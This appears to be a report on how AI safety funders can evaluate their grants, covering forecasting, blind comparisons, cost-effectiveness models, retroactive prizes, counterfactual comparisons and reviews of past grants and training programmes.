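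*Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) describes a pilot that used forecasts to assess life science proposals. For each proposal, reviewers estimated the chance of two outcomes and rated each outcome's scientific and social impact from 1 to 10. Each extra point meant twice the impact, so a 9 represented eight times as much impact as a 6. This let reviewers single out the few projects that might matter enormously. A panel of experts would score the actual impact after the projects ended.

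At the time, Open Philanthropy was the only grantmaker Wu and Dworkin knew of that had publicised its use of internal forecasts about grants, and those forecasts did not directly influence its decisions.

Forecasting is harder when grantees can change their plans, as Wu and Dworkin acknowledge, so it suits project grants better than person-based funding. A team that disproves its own idea may miss every target and still have done something useful. Wu and Dworkin suggest asking reviewers how valuable such a result would be, though they left this out of the pilot to save reviewers' time.

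The easiest way to game a Brier score is to fund predictable projects. A calibrated grantmaker whose projects all have a 95 per cent chance of success can expect a score of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 if they all have a 50 per cent chance. Rewarding low scores would therefore discourage the risky grants that many AI safety funders want to make. A fairer test is to compare the scores of two people who forecast the same grants. Someone other than the grantmakers should write the questions and judge the results, since grantmakers could otherwise choose easy targets or interpret them generously.

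### Blind comparisons of finished work

Funders can also ask experts to judge finished projects without telling them who funded the work. Comparing projects in pairs is probably easier than scoring them, because an assessor only has to say which of the two is better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* rated papers with two- or three-way answers after abandoning a finer scale because of doubts about applying it consistently.

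A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each project a strength, and the chance that an assessor prefers project A to project B is

a / (a + b),

where a and b are the two strengths. If assessors prefer A three times out of four, A is three times as strong as B. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons, so no assessor has to read every project.

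Having three assessors spend half an hour on each of 60 projects would take 90 hours and cost a modest $18,000 at $200 an hour. But blinding works poorly in a field where experts recognise one another's work. Assessors also can't see private advice or confidential research, and those who share the funder's assumptions may repeat its mistakes. Grantees could game the ranking by submitting only their best output, so the funder should decide what the assessors read, or choose it at random.

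### Where trainees go and who uses the work

Training programmes often report the share of their alumni who work in AI safety. The figure is easy to calculate but depends on who replies to the survey. If 60 of 100 alumni reply and 48 of them work in the field, the programme can report 80 per cent. The true figure could be from 48 to 88 per cent, depending on what the other 40 are doing. A programme can also raise its figure by admitting people who were about to enter the field anyway.

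Funders also disagree about which careers count as successes. Many would be pleased if a trainee joined a safety team at Anthropic. But *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, in which Max Harms explains the fund's first grants, lists the risk that promising grantees will go to Anthropic or otherwise contribute to AI capabilities. A programme should therefore publish how many alumni work in each kind of job, so that funders can apply their own standards.

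Use by AI companies or governments is closer to what many grants are for. A funder can record each time a company runs a grantee's test or a government adopts a proposal, then ask the company or government what it would have done otherwise. But a company may mention a safety test in a report without changing anything because of it, and several campaign groups may each claim full credit for the same law. The measure also undervalues work that companies have reasons to ignore, such as research critical of their products.

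Adoption can even make things worse. Harms worries that companies could use corrigibility research to make their systems seem to accept correction when they don't. Funders who tracked only adoption would count that as a success, so they should also find out whether the work improved a decision.

### Quality-adjusted research years

In its 2023 cost-effectiveness models, the Center for AI Safety tried to measure training programmes, prizes and conference events on one scale. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

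For each participant, the models calculate

QARYs = s × a × the sum over a career of (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI),

where s adjusts for the type of job and a for ability. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

In a simplified example, a $200,000 programme persuades ten undergraduates to work on safety. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and working for 58 years. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 per million dollars. The example ignores how quickly AI may change. If research stops being useful three years from now, each student contributes only 0.02 QARYs and the programme's value falls to 1 QARY per million dollars.

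The full models discount research by 20 per cent a year, so a year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now. They also produce results that are hard to take literally:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9m | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
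| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

It is hard to believe that one social event was worth 150 years of research, or that it was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship. The models leave out the fellowship's aims beyond technical safety research, and the Center called the assumptions first guesses.

The QARY models also give no value to lobbying or government work. Whoever sets the weights can largely determine the ranking. In one comparison, a year of a scientist's work counts as 84 QARYs, mainly because the models assume the scientist is ten times as able as average and the topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

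The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The stipends look only 2.4 times as cost-effective as the student group, so a modest change to one programme's estimates could reverse their ranking. A funder choosing between them would learn more by checking what former participants are doing than by refining the formula.

### Paying for work after it is finished

A retroactive prize rewards research that already exists, so the judge can see the result instead of predicting it. The Corrigibility Research Fund relies heavily on such prizes. Harms argues in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) that these prizes reward results, spare researchers from writing an application and draw attention to good ideas. They may also buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people will work towards a prize that only a few can win.

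The fund awarded about two dozen researchers a total of $27,000 in prizes in July and another $48,000 by the end of September. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, calls the awards "more ad-hoc than I'd like" and warns against taking their exact sizes too seriously. The awards are also an incomplete guide to the best work, because Harms deliberately passed over several famous contributors. The fund's rules also exclude Harms, Harms's family and current staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Harms works.

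The first award listed was $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper on building goals that lead an AI to accept correction. Harms had missed the paper when it came out in 2025. It appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, so ordinary peer reviewers also thought well of it.

Hudson received a $20,000 grant from the same fund for later work at a new research group. If Harms eventually awards that work a prize too, the prize will be weak evidence that the grant was a good choice, because the same person will have made both judgements. A funder that wants to use prizes to evaluate its grants should let someone else choose the winners.

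A prize also can't encourage work that researchers finished before they expected a prize. Harms hopes to make the prizes large and regular enough for researchers to plan around them, and the fund intended to award at least $60,000 more in December. For researchers who need money up front, *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* encourages partnerships in which an investor pays for research in return for a share of any later prize. To break even on a $10,000 project, an investor who would receive all of a $14,000 prize would need a 71 per cent chance of winning it. Prizes of this size can therefore support only cheap or very promising projects this way.

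Funders can also announce prize competitions in advance. The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions on two set problems and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus five of $1,000. Entrants knew what the judges wanted, but those who lost had spent time on a problem they might not otherwise have chosen. Once people know a retroactive judge's tastes, they can write for those too, but changing judges from year to year would make this harder.

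### Finding out what would have happened anyway

A successful project might have gone ahead without the grant. Wu and Dworkin therefore calculate a grant's "but for" impact as the project's expected value with the money minus its expected value without it. Suppose two projects would each be worth 64 units if they succeeded. One has an 80 per cent chance of success with the grant and 70 per cent without, so the grant adds 6.4 units. The other has a 30 per cent chance with the grant and 5 per cent without, so the grant adds 16 units.

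They assumed in their pilot that none of the projects could succeed without the money. This was plausible for the unusual research organisations it covered, but would be a poor assumption in AI safety, where a rejected applicant may find other funding. A funder never learns what a funded project would have done without the grant, but it can forecast what every applicant will do if rejected, and check the forecasts for those it turns down. If it expected 70 per cent of them to continue and only 30 per cent did, it has probably been underestimating how much its grants matter.

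A more direct method is to compare applicants just above and below the funding cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did. The funder should:

- save the scores before announcing decisions;
- choose an outcome that both groups could achieve, such as working on AI safety a year later;
- look for everyone in the same public records, because rejected applicants are less likely to answer a survey;
- adjust for any remaining difference in scores.

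Suppose 35 of 50 people just above the cutoff are still in the field after a year, compared with 20 of 50 just below it. The difference is 30 percentage points. Suppose also that the funded group scored slightly higher, and the general relationship between scores and staying in the field suggests that this accounts for 4 of those points. The estimated effect of funding is then 26 points. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 19 points either way.

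Small grant rounds, such as the Corrigibility Research Fund's first, make it hard to measure the effect of funding. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* names eight funded applications and nine near misses, which would make a natural comparison group. But if six of the eight funded applicants and four of the nine near misses were still working on corrigibility next year, the difference could easily be chance. Harms also encouraged rejected applicants to apply elsewhere, so the comparison could understate what funding as a whole achieves.

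Funders without a cutoff could still list the projects they nearly funded and track how they turn out, but staff would have to make the list before knowing the results.

### The limit of small numbers

Suppose a funder wants to know whether regrantors find more major successes than central staff. If 10 per cent of one group's grants are major successes and 15 per cent of the other's are, that would be an important difference. Researchers usually want a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80 per cent power, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of grants needed in each group is approximately

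n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two success rates. For 10 and 15 per cent, n is about 680, so the study would need 1,360 grants. Larger differences are much easier to detect:

| Success rates | Grants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 115 grants in its largest round, in 2026, according to Manifund. At that rate, it would need almost 12 years to reach 1,360 grants. If it split one round into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only a difference at least as large as 10 versus 30 per cent.

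Pooling several funders' records would help, but not enough. The two Coefficient Giving funds in Manifund's digest list 232 grants for 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced 60 awardees in the first round of its Alignment Project. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 115 brings the total to 407, fewer than the 680 the study needs for one group. BlueDot's 1,359 Rapid Grants would almost fill two groups, but they are so small that they are probably the least likely to produce a major success, and a 10 per cent rate would be extraordinary for them.

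Even a study of this size would count every major success equally. If one success did 100 times as much good as another, the method that succeeded more often might not be the better one.

### What a funder can learn within two years

A funder that makes about 100 grants in 2027 could get useful answers to some narrower questions by the end of 2028:

| Question | What the funder needs |
|---|---|
| Are grantmakers overconfident? | Several dated forecasts for each grant |
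| Do small grants keep newcomers in the field? | A year's follow-up of applicants near the cutoff, pooled with other funders' |
| Does one funding route produce clearly better ordinary work? | Blind comparisons of roughly 90 projects from each route |
| Does anyone use the results? | A record of uses, which the funder confirms with the users |

Forecasts are the easiest place to start, because three for each of 100 grants would give the funder 300 results to check. Forecasts about the same project tend to be right or wrong together, so these would contain less information than forecasts about 300 separate projects, but probably enough to reveal serious overconfidence.

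In the same two years, a funder can't measure which method finds more of the rare projects that matter most, or how much its grants reduced the risk of catastrophe. For its few largest grants, it would do better to pay an outsider to write a detailed history of each one. The outsider could interview users, critics and rejected competitors, and describe what would probably have happened without the money.

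## What reviews of past AI safety grants have found

Nobody seems to have published a detailed independent history of any of the field's largest grants. The existing reviews are shorter and mostly cover small grants and training programmes.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of the fund's grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, then judged whether the project had gone as well as expected. Five grants worth $195,000 were left out because of conflicts of interest. These are the results for the other 23:

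| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

On these figures, 48 per cent of the grants met or beat expectations, and they received 41 per cent of the money. (Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent.) If all six unclear grants succeeded, the share would rise to 74 per cent. The unclear grants were the largest on average, at about $48,000 each. Finding no work in a search was weak evidence that a grant had failed, because Sempere followed up on some grants and learned that a few grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

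A project can also meet expectations without doing much good. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and his average views per video then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant better than expected but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is hard to measure. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow was rated "as expected", based largely on the organiser's own account.

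### Open Philanthropy's predictions

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked its staff to make predictions about their grants, such as a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in two more countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 of these predictions across all the funder's causes, including farm animal welfare and global health. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

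The predictions were well calibrated overall. The main exception was that events staff had given more than a 90 per cent chance happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight scored predictions fell in this range, so the size of the error is uncertain. But if five came true, a forecaster with a true accuracy of 95 per cent would do that badly less than 1 per cent of the time.

Staff were less good at telling which events would happen. Their Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.250 for constant 50 per cent forecasts. Slides from Open Philanthropy divide the score into three parts:

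0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty) = 0.217

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and its maximum here was 0.25. A forecaster would score 0.037 by splitting events into two equal groups and correctly giving one a 69 per cent chance and the other 31 per cent. Prieto notes that untrained volunteers in a forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, though on different questions. Staff spent seconds or minutes on most of their forecasts, so more effort might have improved them.

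This is a reason for grantmakers to be modest, but it doesn't show that they choose badly. Someone can be poor at predicting whether a charity will hire two analysts by June and still be good at picking charities. All the predictions were also about grants that staff had recommended, so the study doesn't test the easier task of telling good applications from bad ones. Prieto gives no separate results for AI grants. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, which may have inflated the results.

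### Training programmes

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers hired the consultancy Arb Research to assess it, and Holton and Yagudin (2024) reported the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. Holton investigated independently, but Arb's two directors had attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers commented on a draft.

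Arb Research surveyed AI Safety Camp participants, tracked their careers and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent plausibly become AI safety researchers, which would be about 7 to 13 people from an edition with 130 participants. In a funding appeal, AI Safety Camp cited a preliminary estimate from Arb of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If half of those researchers would have entered the field anyway, each additional one would cost $24,000 to $60,000.

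MATS, which is larger and more selective, reports much higher figures. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment. But only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent. Most respondents were positive about the programme, though one said it had slowed their involvement in the field.

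A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that it over-represents engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. In the summary, the share working at AI safety organisations ranges from 50 to more than 80 per cent, depending on the cohort, but in the accompanying table it is at least 83 per cent in every cohort. In the same table, all 18 respondents from the latest cohort are listed as working at frontier AI companies, and 94 per cent of them as working at AI safety organisations. The categories may overlap, or the analysis may contain an error.

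Other programmes publish even less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 of them, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot says that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how many graduates it counted.

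Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, noticed that the richest organisations tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp has always been short of money, yet it was the only one to publish a full outside assessment. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested in the comments that well-funded programmes have little reason to commission one. If so, funders could give them a reason by asking for an assessment before renewing a grant.

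### Do career counts show an effect?

As with the Howard Hughes investigators, good selection could explain much of MATS's apparent success. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this suggests that such motivated people would probably have entered alignment research without MATS. That is possible, but they might also have been willing to attend unpaid because they expected the programme to help them a great deal.

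Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner. This is a reasonable goal, and a programme could test whether it achieves this by comparing how quickly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants find their first job in the field. So far MATS has relied on alumni's own estimates. In 2024, 10 per cent of them said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months.

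Even if a fellow gets a job because of MATS, an equally good candidate might otherwise have filled it. In the 2025 survey, improved skills were the most common single benefit alumni named (32 mentions), but they also named a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). This gives some reason for concern, because better skills add to what the field can do, while a better CV may only help one applicant beat another, although it can also save employers time in finding good people.

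The MATS waiting list could serve as a comparison group. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on the waiting list. If half of those who stayed on the waiting list were working in AI safety a year later, comparing them with the people who received offers could reliably detect an effect of about 21 percentage points or more.

Accepted and rejected applicants may be fairly similar, because applications predict performance poorly. In three cohorts that MATS (2026) analysed, applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. But mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so the ratings don't measure how well rejected applicants would have done.

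Someone who has worked on ML4Good, another training programme, made the more basic objection that a study of people near the cutoff would miss the best participants. ML4Good's staff expect that the top three in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. But Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which he co-founded, would not exist without MATS. A programme's few largest successes therefore need a separate investigation.

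### ACX Grants

The writer Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, which funds projects in many fields. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, covers 73 grants from two rounds that together cost about $3 million. Alexander asked the grantees for updates and added comments. Seventeen grantees sent nothing that year, and for most of them he relied on earlier updates or public information.

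About seven of the 73 grants were for AI safety from the start. Two went to work that became Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group, and the others supported a journalism fellowship, a workshop, Apart Research and two people's careers. None looks like a clear failure, but three of these grantees sent no update, and Alexander couldn't find the particular journalism programme the grant was for.

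Some grants with other aims also brought people into AI safety. A team writing software for drug trials switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out, and someone who lost an election now works at an AI policy think tank. A count of people entering the field would include both cases, although AI's progress may have influenced the software team more than the grant did.

Alexander was most impressed by Good Ancestors, which received another $65,000 from ACX Grants later in 2025. He credits the group with persuading Australia's government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and thinks its achievements go a substantial way towards justifying the cost of the entire programme. But he does not estimate how likely Australia was to sign without the group, and acknowledges that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful.

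Unlike most reviewers, he also discusses failures by name. An open-source vaccine project seems to have mostly fizzled out, and he writes that he should have predicted this. Two grantees returned their money, one after finding the research harder than expected. Later applicants and funders can learn from reports like these what has already gone wrong.

### Who did the grading

| Review | What it covers | Who judged | Followed rejected applicants? | Result | Failures named? |
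|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 23 grants | Outside researcher | No | 48% met or beat expectations, 26% unclear | Only privately |
| Open Philanthropy | 743 predictions | Usually the staff who made them | No | 51% of predictions came true | No |
| AI Safety Camp | Participants | Consultancy hired by the organisers | No | 5% to 10% plausibly become researchers | – |
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni | Alumni themselves | No | 78% in alignment work | Anonymous criticism |
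| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni | Alumni themselves | No | At least half at AI safety organisations in each cohort | – |
| ACX Grants | 73 grants, about seven on AI safety | The funder, using grantees' updates | No | No overall rate | Some |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Open Philanthropy's 51 per cent isn't a success rate, because a grantmaker may be right to give an ambitious outcome only a 20 per cent chance.

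Most of these judgements came from people with an interest in the answer. In Alexander's first follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated themselves from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Sempere was more independent but had to work from public information, which was insufficient for a quarter of the grants. An outsider who could read a funder's files and call grantees would have more information, and some grantees might be more candid with an outsider than with the person who decides on their next grant.

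Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing its findings. He argues that its staff may judge AI safety work better than a general evaluator, because near-term results can be misleading and experts disagree about which research helps. But Coefficient pays for much of the work it would judge, and when its reports are private, rival programmes can't use them to improve and other donors can't check the reasoning. An outside evaluator could lead the assessment and hire AI safety researchers to judge the technical work.

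Recent reviews by other funders have not filled the gap. In its regranting record, Manifund highlights successes that it chose in hindsight. Grantmaking.ai published a retrospective in August 2026, just after its round, too early to know how the projects would turn out. According to Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund had not published its first report by 1 November.

### Which kinds of grant did well

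Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. Alexander was somewhat disappointed to find that people with recognised credentials usually did better than small, informal start-ups. The two reviews used different methods and covered mostly different projects, which makes their similar findings somewhat more credible.

But established people may only seem to do better because their work is easier to find. They publish under their own names, have websites and know how to write a progress update. They may also have needed the grant less. Alexander raises this concern about one of the best performers, an animal welfare group that already had Open Philanthropy's support.

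The evidence on types of work is weaker. Alexander was enthusiastic about lobbying, though for AI safety this view rests mainly on one organisation. He was ambivalent about science, where grantees could point to papers but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed. He also found that grantees who replied quickly and wrote clear applications tended to do well, and that his early doubts about how a clever idea would pay off were nearly always right. He formed these reasonable rules of thumb after seeing the results.

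The samples are small too. Excluding six unclear grants leaves 17 in Sempere's review, of which 11 met or beat expectations, a share with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 40 to 80 per cent. The grants are also from 2018 and 2019, when AI safety was a much smaller field. These reviews support treating a relevant track record as a good sign, but they aren't enough to decide whether to prefer, say, interpretability research to policy work.

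### Why funders publish little

Lack of time is a common explanation for brief grant write-ups. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives the fund's reasons for $875,150 of grants to 21 recipients. Habryka explained in *November 2019 short grant writeups* that the fund's managers were too busy by that autumn to write as much. The fund's last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed.

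Privacy is another reason. Sempere wrote an assessment of each grantee but shared the full version only privately, including with some of the fund's managers. Most grantees had taken a reasonable risk, and a bad public review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. Publicity can also damage policy work. One ACX grantee with a political career thought it unwise to reveal more, and a team that advocates for a pandemic response unit at the US drug regulator asked Alexander not to discuss its progress.

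These reasons justify keeping some details private, but they are weaker for the largest grants. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omits its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute, although Coefficient has announced all three. The three grants total about $240 million, roughly as much as all 75 grants the database lists for 2026 under Coefficient's main AI fund. An outsider using the database to study Coefficient's choices would miss some of the most important ones.

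Publishing so little matters more as funders give more, because each lesson could improve more later grants. Open Philanthropy's staff used to make about one prediction for every $1 million they gave. If they still do, they will make about 1,000 for this year's grants, more than the 2022 study scored. Publishing the results separately for AI grants would show whether staff have become better at predicting which projects will succeed.

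Outside reviews would also be cheap compared with the grants. Paying an outsider $200 an hour to spend ten hours on each of the 232 grants that Coefficient's two main funds listed for 2025 would cost $464,000, or about 0.1 per cent of the money granted. If each review also took an hour of a grantmaker's time, grantmakers would spend about six working weeks in total. The funder could publish totals for small grants without naming anyone, as Sempere did. It could give organisations that received more than $1 million a chance to correct mistakes, then name them.
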